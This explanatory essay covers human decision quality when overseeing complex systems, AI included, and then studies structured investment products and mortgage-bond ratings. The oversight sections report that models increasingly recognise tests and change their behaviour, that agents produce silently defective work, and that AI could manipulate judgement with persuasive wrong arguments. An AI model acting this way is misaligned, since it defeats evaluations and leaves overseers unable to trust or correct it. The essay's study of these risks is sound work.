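# Human decision quality in complex environments and the oversight of AI

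## What overseers do and how complexity makes it harder

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to judge an AI system's output or behaviour and to approve, correct or stop it. Whether oversight works depends largely on decision quality, which is how often and how closely a person's decisions match the best ones available given the information at hand. Decision quality tends to fall as complexity grows. Complexity here means the number of parts, rules and interactions a person must take into account to decide correctly. Finance, bank regulation and heavy industry faced this problem decades before anyone supervised an AI model.

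In January 2026, one such overseer was working remotely from Novi, Michigan, answering prompts from driverless cars. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and its software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reports that the overseer replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash.

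The car had correctly stopped, and the human check set it moving again. School buses were already a known weakness. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had issued a recall the month before, when officials in Texas reported at least 19 illegal passes in the school year so far.

### Four steps

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and point out that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. In more detail, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do about it, and act in time. An incorrect "No" about a school bus could come from a failure at any of the first three steps. The agent might overlook the stop arms, see them but misread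 what they mean, or see the scene correctly but misjudge what the question was for.

As the number of elements grows, it gets harder to notice the one that matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. Participants using the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps interleaved with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The speed is useful, but the added confidence is a drawback because accuracy did not improve with it.

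Interactions between parts hinder understanding the most, and they multiply faster than the parts do. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten parts give 45 pairs and twenty give 190. Every part can look fine even when two of them interact wrongly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Others had the evidence but misinterpreted it, a failure of understanding that better perception would not have prevented.

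A system has hidden state when facts that determine what it does next do not appear on the overseer's screen, such as a setting that someone changed an hour ago or an assumption that an agent made at step three of forty. Hidden state weakens situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what a system is doing now and what it will do next. An overseer who lacks it can read every output correctly and still be surprised by the next one. The agent in Novi also needed some situation awareness, since answering "No" is safe only for someone who knows what the car will do with the answer.

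At the decision step, overseers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The school bus case does not fit this definition, because the software asked a question without suggesting an answer. Complexity makes accepting suggestions more tempting, because each added part makes a suggestion more work to check, while accepting it still takes one click. Some overseers have little to decide. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

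Speed makes the last step harder. A reviewer who can check 50 outputs a day but receives 60 is 300 behind after a month. Either the outputs wait, or the reviewer starts to skim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out conditions under which reviewers end up skimming: review capacity grows slowly, an open population of submitters can easily expand its output, and the reviewers or the organisations deploying the AI take the blame for detected errors. When volume persistently exceeds capacity under those conditions, review becomes nominal. Even a reviewer who keeps pace may suffer approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests that were nearly all harmless.

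### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how good a check is. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose a reviewer faces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad, and has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
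| Bad outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 57.5 | 942.5 | 1,000 |

So roughly 50 of the 58 flags, or 86%, are false, even though the reviewer is wrong about only one sound output in twenty. Sound outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Raising the hit rate to 100% would only reduce the share of false flags to 83%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would reduce it to 55%.

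This reviewer is less accurate than somebody who approves everything unread, who would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 where the reviewer makes 51 or 52. A measure of decision quality therefore has to count how much harm mistakes do as well as how often they happen. The review catches 8 bad outputs and raises 49.5 false flags, so, leaving aside the reviewer's wages, it is worthwhile whenever letting a bad output through does more than about six times as much harm as a false flag. The ratio is surely far above six for a car passing a school bus, but probably not for a clumsy sentence in an internal memo.

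Experiments also have to report the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate. A reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, so readers cannot distinguish that reviewer from an accurate one by hit rate alone.

### Two ways AI adds complexity

AI can make the overseer's job harder by producing output that is increasingly long and difficult to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. An expert who could follow each of forty technical reports if given a day for each could not follow all forty in a week. The paper also calls approval without comprehension meaningless. That is right about approval as a check on quality, but slightly too strong overall, because a signature still establishes who is responsible for a mistake.

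AI activity also changes the world that overseers must understand, even for overseers who never use AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, which are research papers posted before peer review. Once authors began using large language models, they produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, and the size of the rise varied with their field and background. If a screener's pile grew by those percentages and their hours stayed the same, the time available per paper would fall to between 81% and 53% of its old level, even if no paper became harder to read. Gaube and colleagues point to two further sources of change, interdependence among multiple AI agents and model drift, which is a change in a model's effectiveness over time. Either can leave an overseer with an outdated idea of what is normal.

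Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, takes this worry further than most. Machine learning models often perform badly on inputs unlike the examples they learned from, and can do worse still on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human judgement, and moral judgement in particular, to be different. Even without anyone intending harm, AI could take people outside the range of situations in which their judgement developed, by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or by answering a sincere request for help with arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation would be worse. A manipulator can easily measure success by whether the target now agrees, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.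 Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and badly outside it, which is a stronger claim than the accepted view that people have occasional blind spots.

People can stop and think, and explicit reasoning has served them well in environments very different from those in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures barely different from the ones they learned from. Dai grants that intuition and reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe, and a safeguard that mostly works against human persuaders may fail against a stronger persuader.

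Experiments could settle some of this. The tasks would need known right answers, because judgements on questions of value often can't be scored. Experimenters would give the same people familiar and unfamiliar cases with equal numbers of parts and interactions, so that only novelty varied. They would record confidence as well as accuracy, because people who know they are out of their depth can ask for help or withhold approval. If Dai is right, accuracy will drop without a matching drop in confidence, and recovery will be slow at best, whereas if the objection is right, a little time and discussion will repair most of the damage. The misplaced confidence in *Looks Fine to Me* supports Dai's view only slightly, because checking code is familiar work for people who program.

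### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the overseer's job for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements match the four steps fairly closely. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

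Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it defines as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) glosses this as overtrust. The legal definition is looser than the psychological one because it does not require that contrary evidence be available. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still show it, and the article does not set a hit rate. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that oversight rules of this kind presuppose that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

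None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

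### Decline on the human side and on the AI side

Oversight can also get worse even if the overseer stays as capable as before. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based on interviews with 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. Nearly all of them start in the AI system. For instance, today's models often reason in text that people can read, but future designs may reason in internal states that people cannot. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which undermines the tests. The experts disagreed about how likely some of these changes are, including the move to unreadable reasoning. The institute's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing techniques largely work for today's systems but rest on foundations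 that are likely to erode.

Oversight can decline on the human side or the AI side. If a person must review twice as many outputs from an unchanged AI system, any loss of decision quality is on the human side. If the AI's reasoning stops being readable while the person and the workload stay the same, the loss is on the AI side. The subject here is the human side, including the loss of skill that automation can cause. The two sides overlap in practice. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, writing in a personal capacity, counts tasks that are harder for humans to understand as part of the dominant problem.

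### Why older fields count as evidence

Direct evidence about people overseeing AI is recent and comes mostly from small experiments on short tasks. Older fields can also study real outcomes. Investors eventually learn what a product paid, investigators can reconstruct what a control room displayed in the minutes before an accident, and engineers have had decades to redesign the displays and see whether operators did better. Gaube and colleagues note that research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production has long dealt with similar questions, although they think the scale and opacity of current AI call for new forms of oversight. The case for borrowing from those fields is that human attention and memory have hardly changed, even though the technology has.

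*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons why the comparison could still fail. First, AI systems are likely to make errors that do not resemble human ones, so knowing where colleagues usually slip may not help a reviewer find them. Second, training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that people do not spot. Faults in a pump are not selected in this way. The nearest precedent is strategic complexity in finance, which is complexity added by a party that gains when the overseer or buyer misjudges. A seller may add it deliberately, but a training process can produce something similar without any intent.

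The comparison will also look too pessimistic if scalable oversight succeeds. Its methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided, by giving them a capable assistant. Control-room operators in the 1970s had no such assistant to explain the panel to them.

An experiment would help show how far decades of experience with human mistakes can guide the oversight of AI. Researchers could mix human and AI errors of matched severity into the same set of work, then compare how often reviewers catch each kind, while also counting false alarms. Similar catch rates would support applying the lessons of that experience to AI. If reviewers caught most of the human errors but few of the AI ones, those lessons would be a poor guide to how well people can oversee AI.

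## Households choosing structured investment products in Europe

Strategic complexity is easiest to study where the seller's gain and the buyer's loss are both sums of money, as they are with retail structured products. Banks design these investments for households. The payout follows a formula, fixed in advance, based on the price of something else, usually a share or a stock market index. Banks build the products out of options, contracts whose value depends on whether a price ends up above or below some level. The European market held 770 billion euros in 2012, about 3% of the continent's financial savings (Célérier and Vallée, 2016, *Catering to investors through product complexity*). The buyer makes one decision, at the start. Buyers who leave early usually pay a significant penalty, and some products run for ten years, so buyers rarely learn from a mistake.

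### How Jayanne 4 worked

In February 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole offered its retail customers a fund called Jayanne 4. The press release, Crédit Agricole's *Jayanne 4, a new capital-guaranteed investment fund* (2007), presented it as a way to invest in the stock market while limiting the risk to one's capital. Customers put in more than 2 billion euros. The payout depended on four share indices, covering large companies in the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan:

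1. In each of the first three years, the fund credited 5%.
2. In each of the next five years, it credited another 5% if the worst of the four indices stood at or above its starting level, and nothing otherwise.
3. Every six months the fund recorded how far the basket of four indices had risen since the start. It averaged all the readings and capped the result at 100%.
4. After eight years, savers got their money back plus either the sum of the credits or the averaged basket gain, whichever was larger.

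If 100 euros become *P* euros after eight years, the yearly return is (*P*/100)^(1/8) − 1. That gives:

| Outcome | Payout per €100 | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed floor (three credits) | €115 | 1.76% |
| All eight credits, with a smaller basket gain | €140 | 4.30% |
| Best case (basket gain at the cap) | €200 | 9.05% |
| Actual payout in 2015 | €116 | 1.87% |

There cannot have been a credit after the third year, because even one would have brought the payout to at least €120. The worst index must therefore have been below its starting level at all five yearly checks. The one euro above the floor came from the basket, whose average gain was 16%.

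Savers would most easily underrate the effect of averaging. If a basket rose in a straight line to 30% above its starting level, its average gain would be only about 16%. For the average to reach the 100% cap, the basket would have to finish 188% up. The yearly credits are even harder to judge because their value depends on the chance that all four indices are up at once, which depends on how each of the six pairs of indices moves together. The guarantee and the best case are easy to understand, but estimating the likely result between them takes a computer simulation.

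The poor payout doesn't prove that buying was a bad decision, since nobody in early 2007 knew a financial crisis was coming. Researchers need to study many products to find out whether complicated formulas are bad for savers in general.

### What each added feature cost

Célérier and Vallée collected data on about 55,000 products that more than 400 distributors sold in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. The data included a standard English description of every payoff formula. They wrote a program that measured each formula's complexity in three ways, by counting its features (such as a cap or an average over time), its scenarios (mostly by looking for words like "if" and "otherwise"), and the characters in its description.

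Structured products differ in how they calculate payouts. Unigarant, a German product from 2002, returned the saver's money plus half of any rise in the Euro Stoxx 50 index. Fixeo, which Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, ended after 18 months and paid 112% of the amount invested if the same index was at or above its starting level. Otherwise it ran for three years. It then paid 124% if the index was at or above its starting level, and 100% if the index was below that level but had kept at least 60% of it. If the index had fallen further, the saver lost the same percentage as the index.

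| | Unigarant | Fixeo | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Characters | 226 | 636 | 510 |

None of these measures is perfect. The first treats every feature as equally hard to understand, and the second misses the kind of averaging that Jayanne 4 used. But their results are broadly similar, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period, with almost no dip during the financial crisis.

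Banks advertised these products by their headline rate, the yearly return in the best case. Among products that paid a fixed coupon, it averaged 8.2%, while the benchmark five-year interest rate averaged 3.7%. Headline rates were 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra feature. When interest rates fell by one point, the gap between headline and benchmark rates widened by 0.64 points, so headline rates fell by only about a third of a point. The products also became riskier, and by 2009 those that could lose all of the saver's money accounted for 23% of sales by value.

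Célérier and Vallée priced 141 products based on the Euro Stoxx 50 to measure the banks' markup, which is the difference between what the saver pays and what it costs the bank to hedge its promise. The markup averaged 0.76% a year, or 3.8% over five years, and disclosed fees brought the five-year total to 7%. Each extra feature added 0.34 percentage points a year to the markup, but disclosed fees had no significant relationship with complexity, so comparing them would not have shown savers that the more complex products cost more.

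Products with more features also had lower returns. Products with a known final result earned an average of 2% a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment of the same length. The paper gives two figures for the reduction in annual return per extra feature, 0.58 percentage points in the text and 0.40 in the regression table. The table's figure is probably right. If so, most of the lost return went to the bank, because 0.40 is close to the extra markup. However, final results were available for fewer than half of the relevant matured products, and the comparison adjusts for risk only crudely.

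Savings banks, whose customers are mainly rural and on low to middle incomes, sold the most complex products. After adjusting for product type, their products had 0.24 more features and 0.47 more scenarios than those of commercial banks. Private banks, which serve the wealthy, also sold products with more features than those of commercial banks (0.20 more), though the difference in scenarios was not significant. The evidence that banks aim complexity at the people least able to handle it is therefore weaker than the evidence that complexity costs savers money.

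These effect sizes all come from the June 2016 working paper. The abstract of the published version, Célérier and Vallée's *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), reports the same links between complexity, headline rates, risk and profit, but does not mention savings banks or later returns.

American evidence on price is similar. Henderson and Pearson (2011), in *The dark side of financial innovation*, examined 64 issues of a popular product whose payout depended on individual shares. The price averaged almost 8% above their estimate of fair value, so a buyer who paid $1,000 got something worth about $926. On reasonable assumptions about the shares, the buyer's expected return was slightly below zero, which is worse than the return on a savings account.

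### Two nearly identical products

A markup has to cover the cost of designing and selling a product, so a markup alone doesn't prove that complexity misled anyone. *Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) provides stronger evidence by comparing closely matched products. In one pair, the same bank issued both products on the same day, based on the same share. The simple one advertised a 9.5% coupon and protection against the first 20% of any fall in the share price. The other advertised an 18% coupon and 35% protection, which looks better on both counts, but under its fine print all protection would end if the share was down by more than 35% on any day before the product matured.

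If both products run for a year, they pay as follows:

| What the share does | Simple product | Product with the extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ends level and never falls far | +9.5% | +18% |
| Ends down 30%, never having been down 35% | −0.5% | +18% |
| Falls 40%, then recovers to end down 10% | +9.5% | +8% |
| Falls 40%, then recovers to end down 30% | −0.5% | −12% |
| Ends down 40% | −10.5% | −22% |

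Neither product is better in every row, so to choose well, a household needs to know how likely each row is. Prices of listed options contain that information, and Vokata used them to work out the headline returns that more than 28,000 American products would have had without their extra conditions. The conditions raised headline returns by 11 percentage points on average, more than 85% of the average headline return. Each extra point of headline return raised the product's actual return by at most 0.1 points a year before fees, while buyers paid an extra 0.38 to 0.56 points a year in fees.

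The timing of sales also suggests that buyers were looking at the headline rate, which banks often fix before the sales period begins. When the cost of the extra conditions changed before the rate was fixed, banks adjusted the rate and sales followed, but when the cost changed afterwards, sales did not react. Vokata estimates that buyers overpaid by $1.6 billion over ten years. The median investment was $25,000.

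### Better risk sharing or strategic complexity?

Banks have a respectable reason to write complicated payoff formulas. Some savers want a share of the stock market's gains but can't bear its losses, and most of them can't easily trade options themselves, so a bank can do it for them. On this view, each feature moves a risk to someone who minds it less, and a product has to be complex to fit the saver well. The rival view is that banks add features to raise the advertised rate and hide what the saver gives up in exchange.

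The best evidence for risk sharing comes from Sweden, where products with a capital guarantee spread quickly between 2002 and 2007. Calvet, Célérier and colleagues (2023), in *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?*, found that households' expected portfolio returns rose as they adopted these products, especially among those who had previously avoided risk. A saver who would otherwise have left everything in a deposit account can gain even from an overpriced guarantee. This supports offering a guarantee, but a guarantee needs only a simple formula, like the one-feature formula used in Unigarant.

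Under both views, complex products should have higher headline rates and more risk, so neither finding favors one view over the other. Célérier and Vallée's other results fit risk sharing badly. For risk sharing to explain them, savers would have had to want more complicated risks whenever interest rates fell, and those on modest incomes would have needed some of the most intricate products. Many features, such as averaging, also don't clearly raise or lower risk. Vokata's pairs of nearly identical products from the same bank are even harder to explain away, because they should cost about the same to design. In Vokata's simulations, a rational investor would pay nothing for the extra conditions.

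As Vokata (2022) points out, researchers cannot observe how much a product is worth to its buyer, and some buyers may value things that the models leave out. Still, even if risk sharing explains why a basic guaranteed product exists, strategic complexity better explains the extra features. Banks need not have meant to confuse anyone. The 2017 abstract describes complexity as "a by-product of banks catering to yield-seeking investors", and savers lose the same amount whether the bank meant to confuse them or only wanted a high headline rate.

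Complexity need not be bad for buyers. Asriyan and colleagues (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a designer who chooses both the quality of a product and how hard it is to inspect. In their model, products become more complex and better when the designer's interests move closer to the buyer's, but more complex and worse when demand rises or competition among designers weakens.

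A similar pattern appears in Brazil. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) uses regulatory records of 43,223 products and 150,942 investors from 2016 to 2019. Complex products returned 3.5% less than simple ones after adjusting for issuer, distributor, underlying asset and date. In the raw figures, inexperienced investors earned 2.6 percentage points a year less on complex products than on simple ones. The difference was 5.86 points more favourable for experienced investors, who earned about 3.3 points more on complex products.

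Experience here means having held shares or derivatives before buying a first structured product. The experienced group was on average younger and less wealthy, and less likely to have a degree, so the result doesn't come from education or money. Nor does it show that they understood the formulas. They bought more often through independent brokers, who offer the products of several banks and can screen out poor ones, and the losses from complexity were concentrated in products that banks sold directly. Part of the skill lay in knowing whom to buy from. (Professional assessors are a separate case, for which mortgage-backed securities before 2008 are the better test.)

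In France, outside distributors sell unusual and complicated products through life insurance more often than banks' own branches do, according to Pôle commun AMF-ACPR's *Distribution, frais et performance des produits structurés* (2026), a study by the joint unit of the country's two financial regulators. The idea for a new product usually comes from the distributor who will sell it, so even an independent adviser may have helped write the payout formula that a saver relies on them to judge.

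### Disclosure and suitability tests

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and the evidence for it is poor. The term sheets Vokata studied disclosed the extra conditions in technical language below the two bold numbers, and buyers still overpaid. European rules that took effect in 2007 made distributors disclose their fees. Célérier and Vallée suspect that this gave banks a stronger reason to hide their profit in the formula, where the rules did not require them to disclose it.

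Documents for structured products could be clearer. In a study commissioned by the AMF, France's markets regulator, readers found them dense and too technical, as the trade news service SRP reported in *France market review October 2018* (2018). Eight years later, the Pôle commun AMF-ACPR study found that costs were still hard to understand because they are built into the product indirectly. But nobody seems to have shown that clearer documents lead European savers to choose better structured products.

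Suitability tests assess whether a product fits the customer. The 2007 rules introduced them for complex products but classed most structured products as "non-complex", because these products took the legal form of ordinary investment funds. Later rules closed that gap, but practice has lagged behind. Pôle commun AMF-ACPR looked at 11 firms that advise ordinary savers on structured debt securities. All had a questionnaire on the client's knowledge and experience, but only three were satisfactory. Others relied on clients' self-ratings, used yes-or-no questions, or contained nothing specific to structured products.

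A similar check on the seller's side requires producers and distributors each to define a target market, meaning the kinds of customer a product is for. Most distributors copied the producer's definition without analysing it, so their check added nothing. Of the 50 securities that had a target market, 14 had one that included the least knowledgeable investors, and some of those 14 were very risky or used indices that are hard to understand. The firms were chosen to be representative rather than at random, so the exact shares matter less than the general pattern of copying.

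### Limits and bans

France went further in October 2010, when its markets regulator and its banking and insurance supervisor at the time set four criteria for identifying products that savers are likely to misjudge (AMF and ACP, 2010). One criterion limits the payoff formula to three mechanisms. A product over the limit may still be sold to the public, but its marketing must warn that the regulator considers it too complex for non-professional investors. AMAFI, a French industry association, says this warning works as a ban because no distributor will risk selling a product that carries it.

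The limit applies only where the saver's capital is at risk, so it would not have applied to Jayanne 4, which had a guarantee. Fixeo's buyers could lose everything, but Célérier and Vallée count only three features in it, so it would have been within the limit if the regulator counted the same way.

The regulator evaluated its own rule ten years later. AMF (2020) studied 6,217 products sold in France between 2001 and 2018 and found that the number of mechanisms fell sharply after 2010. The number of scenarios also rose, which offset part of the gain, and newly created indices increasingly replaced familiar ones. Designers had kept to the limit but put some of the complexity into features the rule did not count. The most complex products still performed worst. The study compares France before and after the rule, but not with a similar country that had no limit, so other causes could explain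 some of the change.

Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA, chose a voluntary moratorium. It announced that from 1 August 2011 it would publish a list of distributors that agreed not to sell particularly complex products to ordinary savers, and that it might remove any that broke the agreement (FSMA, 2011). *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected* explains that the moratorium, unlike the French limit, covers products with capital protection. Most Belgian products had such protection.

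Belgium's moratorium clearly stops some products. The FSMA blocked 46 in 2014, according to SRP's *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*. Of the products with new features that it examined, it blocked 10 of 35 in 2019, 12 of 38 in 2020, 4 of 20 in 2021 and 5 of 16 in 2022, SRP reports. SRP adds that the problem in 2020 was often an index that a bank had created itself, much as in France. The number of blocked products fell, but the share stayed between a fifth and a third from 2019 to 2022, so after a decade issuers were still proposing products that the FSMA would block. The FSMA concludes in its *Introductory Brochure* that the moratorium has substantially reduced complexity.

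Norway banned sales of structured products to retail investors in 2008, the only European country to do so during the period Célérier and Vallée studied. A ban prevents designers from moving complexity elsewhere in the product, but it also removes the simple guarantees that seem to have helped cautious Swedish investors. Whether Norwegian savers ended up better off depends on what they bought instead.

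No published evaluation appears to answer that question for Norway, or to measure whether the French and Belgian limits improved savers' decisions or returns. The French study comes closest, but it measures the products rather than people's choices. Comparing Norwegian households with Swedish ones after 2008 would be a sensible start, though the effects of the ban would be hard to separate from those of the financial crisis, which came in the same year.

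## Experts rating mortgage-backed securities before 2008

Unlike households, which buy structured products a few times in their lives, the analysts who rated American mortgage bonds before 2008 did this work for a living, with models and data. Their record therefore tests whether expertise protects people against complexity. They worked for credit rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, which grade bonds by how likely investors are to receive the promised payments. The top grade, AAA, was meant to be rare. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues had an AAA rating, compared with roughly 60% of the products that banks built by repackaging loans.

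### Turning risky loans into safe bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays out of a collection of home loans. The bank puts the loans into a separate legal entity (pooling) and sells ranked claims on the pool (tranching). Losses hit the lowest-ranking claim, the junior tranche, first. The senior tranche loses money only after the claims below it have lost everything.

The smallest example has two loans, each of which either pays $1 or fails and pays nothing. The bank sells two claims of $1 each. The senior claim fails only if both loans fail, and the junior claim fails if either does. If each loan fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and the junior claim fails 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. The loans are as risky as before, but half the money is now in a claim that is a tenth as likely to fail as either loan.

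Junior claims are hard to sell to cautious investors, so the bank can pool the junior claims from two independent pairs of loans and split them again. The new senior part fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 0.19² = 3.6% of the time. It is safer than the original loans, even though it is made from claims that were riskier. Bonds of this general type are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and one built from slices of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

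All of this depends on the analyst's estimates. The table shows what happens if the true failure rate is 20%, or if the rate is right but the loans all fail together:

| Chance of failure | 10%, independent | 20%, independent | 10%, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loan | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Senior claim | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Junior claim | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Senior part of two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |

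An analyst who underestimates the loans' failure rate by a factor of two underestimates the senior claim's failure rate by a factor of four. With three loans and a claim that fails only if all three do, the factor is eight.

If two loans each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 10%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the failure rate of the senior claim, which fails only if both loans do, from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. The junior claim becomes safer, because correlation only moves risk from one claim to the other. Analysts grading tranches had to estimate this correlation, which they could ignore when grading companies one at a time, and they had little history to go on. Lending to subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600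 billion in 2006.

### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues also simulated something closer to a real deal. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, and gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.2 with the others in its pool. A defaulting bond still returned half its value. In each pool the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the total, the mezzanine (middle) tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches, sliced that pool in the same way, and changed one input at a time. The resulting grades, without their plus and minus signs, were:

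| Tranche | Baseline | Default 7.5% | Default 10% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| Mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| Re-pooled mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Off the scale | B | C |
| Re-pooled senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Grades of BB and below are "junk". The re-pooled mezzanine tranche starts at AAA but has lost half its expected payoff at a default rate of 10%. The re-pooled senior tranche keeps its AAA rating until the default rate reaches 12.5%, then drops straight to B, so an analyst who tested only small errors in the default rate would have had no warning. Doubling the default rate lowers the first-round senior tranche's grade but cuts its expected payoff by just 0.01%. The main danger was in the second round of slicing. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs built on other structured assets rose from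 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

House prices then fell, and the loans turned out riskier and more correlated than the models assumed. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 went from AAA to junk. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents in August 2008.

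First-round securities did badly too. *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2016) studied securities backed by subprime and similar loans that banks issued from 1999 to 2007. By August 2013, 37% of those originally rated AAA were in default, along with 80% of the AA group and 95% of the A and BBB groups. "Default" here includes any loss of principal, however small, and any downgrade to roughly CCC or below, so AAA investors lost much less than 37% of their money. The top grades did default less often than the lower ones, so the analysts' expertise helped them roughly rank the securities, but they were badly wrong about how safe any of them were.

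### Longer prospectuses, more defaults

Ghent and colleagues examined whether a deal's complexity was related to this. They measured complexity by the number of loan groups, the number of securities, and the length of the prospectus supplement and of two of its main parts. The average supplement was 147 pages long. The most complex deal in the sample had 68 securities and a 391-page supplement.

Among AAA securities, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher, which is 17% of the average rate (18% in the published version, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019). Weak loans need more engineering to produce a safe bond, so complex deals could have contained worse loans, but if the engineering had worked, their AAA bonds would have been as safe as any others. The relationship held among deals from the same underwriter, and allowing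 for how the underlying loans performed made little difference. One possible reason is that intricate payment rules let cash flow to the lower tranches while the loans are doing well, which leaves less for the senior ones later. Issuers usually owned the lowest tranche.

Investors, most of them large institutions, did not ask for higher yields on complex deals. They were using information beyond the grades, since within a grade, the securities on which they demanded higher yields defaulted more often, but they still missed the added risk of complex deals. Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, found something similar in about 40,000 commercial mortgages. Loans in more complex deals did worse, and prices did not reflect it. That result is weaker evidence of strategic complexity, because an honest deal designer would also put bad loans into elaborate deals.

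Simpler deals may help. In *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities*, Billio, Dufour and colleagues (2023) found that after the European Union announced rules to make securitisations simpler, new mortgages had annual delinquency rates up to 0.38% lower than before. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and it measures the quality of the loans rather than the raters' judgement.

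### When traders know they are confused

People who find something hard to value can protect themselves by refusing to trade except at a very good price. Carlin, Kogan and Lowery (2011), in *Trading Complex Assets*, tested whether they do. Seventy University of Texas students took part in sessions of 15 periods. In each period, they had three minutes to deduce the value of one security from the contents and prices of four baskets of securities. Every problem had an exact answer, but the simple ones could be solved almost by inspection, while the complex ones took real work. Students got 72% of the simple problems right and 31% of the complex ones.

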